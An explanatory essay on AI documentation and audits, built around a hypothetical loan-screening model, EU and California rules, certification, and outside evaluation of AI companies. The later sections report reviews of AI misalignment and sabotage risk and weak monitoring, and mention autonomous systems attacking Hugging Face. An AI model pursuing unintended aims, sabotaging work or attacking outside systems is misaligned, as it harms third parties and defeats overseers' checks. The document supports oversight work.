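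The fourth check matters most to a lender, but small lenders can rarely do it alone. To measure LoanScreen's accuracy for young self-employed borrowers to within five percentage points, a lender would need the outcomes of about 330 loans to that group. If the group makes up 4% of its borrowers, the lender would need records of more than 8,000 loans, which would take more than eight years to collect at 1,000 loans a year. Several lenders could pool their records, or the vendor could collect results from all its customers.

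The card's average may also be wrong for a lender with a different mix of borrowers, even if the figure for each group is correct. At a lender where a fifth of borrowers are young and self-employed, LoanScreen's overall accuracy would be about 88% instead of 92%.

Who pays for a check affects how far a buyer can rely on it. A certifier is usually paid by the company it examines, so it has some reason to be lenient. A nonprofit evaluator can refuse the company's money but still needs its permission to see anything private. A regulator can demand documents but probably lacks the staff to test every product. The practitioners Fischer and colleagues interviewed cared a great deal about the label issuer's credibility but disagreed on whether providers should certify their own models or use a third party.

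### Documents that European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. LoanScreen would therefore fall under the Act's strictest documentation rules if the vendor sold it in the EU. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

| Document | Main contents | Who may see it | Applies from |
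|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for a high-risk system | Design, training data, tests, accuracy overall and for particular groups, risk management, changes over time | National authorities, and an outside assessor where the Act requires one | December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring; August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |
| Instructions for use of a high-risk system | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight, maintenance | Organisations that use the system | The same dates |
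| Technical documentation for a general-purpose model | Training, testing, evaluation results, energy use | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | August 2, 2025 |
| Information for companies that build on a general-purpose model | Capabilities, limits, how to integrate it | Those companies | August 2, 2025 |
| Summary of a general-purpose model's training content | Main sources of data | Everyone | August 2, 2025 |

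The 68% figure should appear in LoanScreen's technical documentation, which the lender has no right to see. The lender does get the instructions for use, but these have to cover performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and a vendor could try to argue that it wasn't appropriate here. Loan applicants would have no right to either document.

The Act requires providers to keep the technical documentation up to date, store it for ten years after the system goes on sale, and collect data on how the system performs in use. A "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or its purpose, requires a new assessment. Providers of credit-scoring systems do the assessment themselves. Outside assessors mainly review some biometric systems and products that already needed outside assessment.

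Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving authorities wrong or misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a vendor with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000 for a false or missing entry in its instructions.

None of this applies to LoanScreen yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the rules for uses such as credit were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them by 16 months. The core duties for those uses did not change. *EU AI Act implementation*, from the European research project ALFIE, adds that the amendments simplify the obligations of smaller organisations. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia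 Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mostly gained time. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028.

The delay did not affect general-purpose models. Their providers have had to document them since August 2025, but have until August 2027 for models that were already on sale. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, including by fining providers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two general-purpose documents in the table unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations pose this risk.

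A lender can also take on a provider's duties by accident. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that an organisation takes on provider-level obligations if it substantially modifies someone else's AI system or repurposes it for a high-risk use. A lender that turned a general chat model into a loan screener would have to write technical documentation for a model whose training data it had never seen.

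### The code of practice and its form

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps providers of general-purpose models meet these duties. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, the closest thing in European law to a standard model card. The form marks each item by who should receive it: the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Those companies should normally get any further information they need within 14 days of asking. Authorities have to request their items and explain why they need them.

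Signatories to the code promise to update the form when the model changes and to keep old versions for ten years. A regulator investigating a fault could therefore find out what the provider knew about an earlier version. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the form, so a journalist or a rival may never see it. Providers don't have to sign, and Meta declined to in 2025, but those that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

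### California's transparency reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes more of the required documents public. A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model of this kind or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

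A system card can serve as the report. The law does not require an outside audit, but a company that uses no outside evaluators must disclose that publicly. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security if they describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

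Under SB 53, only large developers face fines, of up to $1 million per violation. The European limit for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. SB 53 also focuses on disasters, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It would not require even the largest developers to publish how often their models are wrong about young self-employed borrowers.

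### A certificate with published audit rules

Companies can also pay for voluntary certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, including how it assesses risks, assigns responsibility and keeps records. Certifiers follow separate published standards when they audit a company against it. In the first audit, they check the company's documents and readiness, then return for a second stage to check whether staff follow the procedures. They audit the company again at least once a year, and the certificate expires after three years unless the company passes a new audit. In many countries, an accreditation body checks the certifiers themselves, which should make them less tempted to favour the companies that pay them.

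These rules are stricter than those behind most AI labels, but they apply to how the company is managed. LoanScreen's vendor could earn the certificate with a sound procedure for testing models and writing cards, even if the model is right about only 68% of young self-employed applicants. For a lender, the certificate is evidence that the card is less likely to contain careless mistakes or be out of date.

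### A card that goes out of date

Suppose LoanScreen's vendor retrains the model on recent loans and releases version 2.2. Lenders that followed version 2.1 had refused many young self-employed applicants, so the new data include even fewer of these borrowers. The vendor tests version 2.2 on the same 10,000 loans as before but leaves the old card on its website.

| Group | On the card (version 2.1) | In use (version 2.2) |
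|---|---|---|
| Salaried, 25 and over | 94% | 95.5% |
| Salaried, under 25 | 90% | 91% |
| Self-employed, 25 and over | 88% | 88% |
| Self-employed, under 25 | 68% | 59% |
| Everyone | 92% | 92.9% |

The vendor can truthfully advertise version 2.2 as more accurate. But a loan officer who judges 64% of young self-employed applicants correctly could still be misled by the old card. It lists LoanScreen's accuracy for that group as 68%, so the officer would sensibly follow LoanScreen. With version 2.2, the officer would then get 590 decisions right per 1,000, compared with 640 without LoanScreen, so 50 more applicants would get the wrong decision.

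Model cards probably often go out of date. According to Mamirov and colleagues, providers rarely update a model's documentation after major changes to the model, and many don't number versions consistently. They offer this as a general observation and don't measure how many cards are out of date.

A card can also go out of date when the model stays the same, for instance if interest rates rise and more borrowers default.

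### Version numbers, triggers and expiry dates

The easiest way to expose an outdated card is to put the model's version number on both the card and the product. A loan officer whose screen shows "LoanScreen 2.2" could then see that a card for version 2.1 is out of date. This works only if the vendor changes the number whenever the model changes. A vendor that hosts the model on its own computers can alter it without telling anyone, and some vendors will call a significant change a minor fix.

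A stronger rule is to list events that require a new card. Both the AI Act and SB 53 use substantial modification as a trigger, and fact sheets require a new version for every change. But small changes can add up without any one of them being substantial. Suppose a vendor must update the card when any group's accuracy falls by three points from one version to the next. Five successive drops of two points would take the young self-employed from 68% to 58% without triggering an update. Comparing each version with the published card would trigger an update at the second drop, when the group's accuracy would be four points below the card's figure. The vendor would still have to test every group each time, which it may not want to pay for.

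Triggers based on changes to the model also miss changes in the borrowers. Expiry dates help, because someone has to review a card that expires after a year even if the model hasn't changed. But a year is arbitrary. Version 2.2 might come out the week after the vendor renews the card, while a stable model may need a new test only every few years. A careless vendor could also change only the date, so renewal should require a test on recent loans.

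### Fingerprints and signed test results

A cryptographic hash function can tie a card to one exact model. It turns a file of any size into a short code, called a fingerprint. Changing a single number in the model changes the fingerprint, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. The vendor would print the fingerprint on LoanScreen's card, and the lender's software would calculate the installed model's fingerprint and show a warning if the two didn't match.

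This would catch the switch to version 2.2 even if the vendor forgot to change the version number, but it has several limits:

- The lender needs the model file. If LoanScreen runs on the vendor's computers, the lender has to trust whatever fingerprint the vendor reports.
- Harmless changes, such as saving the model in another format, also change the fingerprint. Staff who see too many false warnings will start to ignore them.
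- The file is only part of the product. A lender that lowers its cut-off from a 20% risk of default to 15% will refuse more people using the same model.
- A fingerprint works equally well on a card with false figures.

Hardware attestation deals with part of the last problem. Some processors have a protected area where not even the computer's owner can interfere with a running program. The vendor would load the model, the test loans and the testing program into this area. The chip would then sign a statement containing the fingerprints of all three and the result, using a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. A lender could check the signature to confirm that this model scored 68% on these loans, without seeing the model or anyone's loan records.

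The signature would not show that the test was good, because the vendor could still choose easy loans, reuse loans from the training data, or run ten tests and publish the best. A signed result is of little use if the lender receives a different model, so the lender would need proof that the product uses the model that was tested. Buyers would also have to trust the chips, although researchers have repeatedly found ways around their protections. Attestation could make the third level of checking much cheaper for secret models, but the fourth would still depend on the lender's records.

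### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The largest AI companies have begun to let outsiders check their safety documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the report's section on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

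In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could therefore have been too confident.

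The reviewers could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but they relied on Anthropic for the evidence. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and after hearing the company's comments, METR made minor changes that left its conclusions the same.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, Anthropic announced an arrangement that gives a METR team access similar to an employee's, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors.

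*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains why outside evaluators want to be present before a model is finished. It argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of the model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A system card based only on final tests would miss such problems too.

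The terms of access vary considerably.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training records and employees | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; what employees say in discussions needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
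| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) give the details of the Anthropic arrangement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of those organizations' pilots.

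OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics think the company fell short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees that it does not meet Altman's promise. Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

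### What a redaction hides

A company has more to redact when it gives an auditor more access. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's October review, which was based on one document. In November, METR published a study based on much deeper access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

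METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent omission because readers can see where something is missing. But the unraveling argument depends on the assumption that hidden facts are bad, which is less reliable here because Anthropic has a commercial reason to hide good results as well as bad ones.

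Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of the evidence, so its independence matters. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally, but friendships are harder to rule out.

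METR has nevertheless published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In November, METR reviewed the August report's section on the same subject. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These reviews are some evidence of METR's independence, but they don't show what it would do if it might lose access over a harsh conclusion.

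Two features of Transluce's agreement with OpenAI could help. OpenAI covers computing and other practical costs but pays Transluce nothing else. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will see everything, though the public won't. Transluce will also report the conditions it worked under, using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

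### Reviews that go out of date

An outside review can become outdated as quickly as the document it covers. Anthropic's August report described its models as of July 15, and METR's review of the section on misalignment appeared on October 20, more than three months after that date. By then Anthropic had issued a system card for two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the review did not cover.

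METR ties its reviews to particular versions. When Anthropic revised a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions separately and explained how the two reviews differed. It promised another review if the public version changed in a way that materially affected its opinion. In May, METR (2026) made the same promise for its review of the February risk report. A lender could ask LoanScreen's auditor for similar terms, so that a report on version 2.1 names that version and the release of version 2.2 requires a new report.
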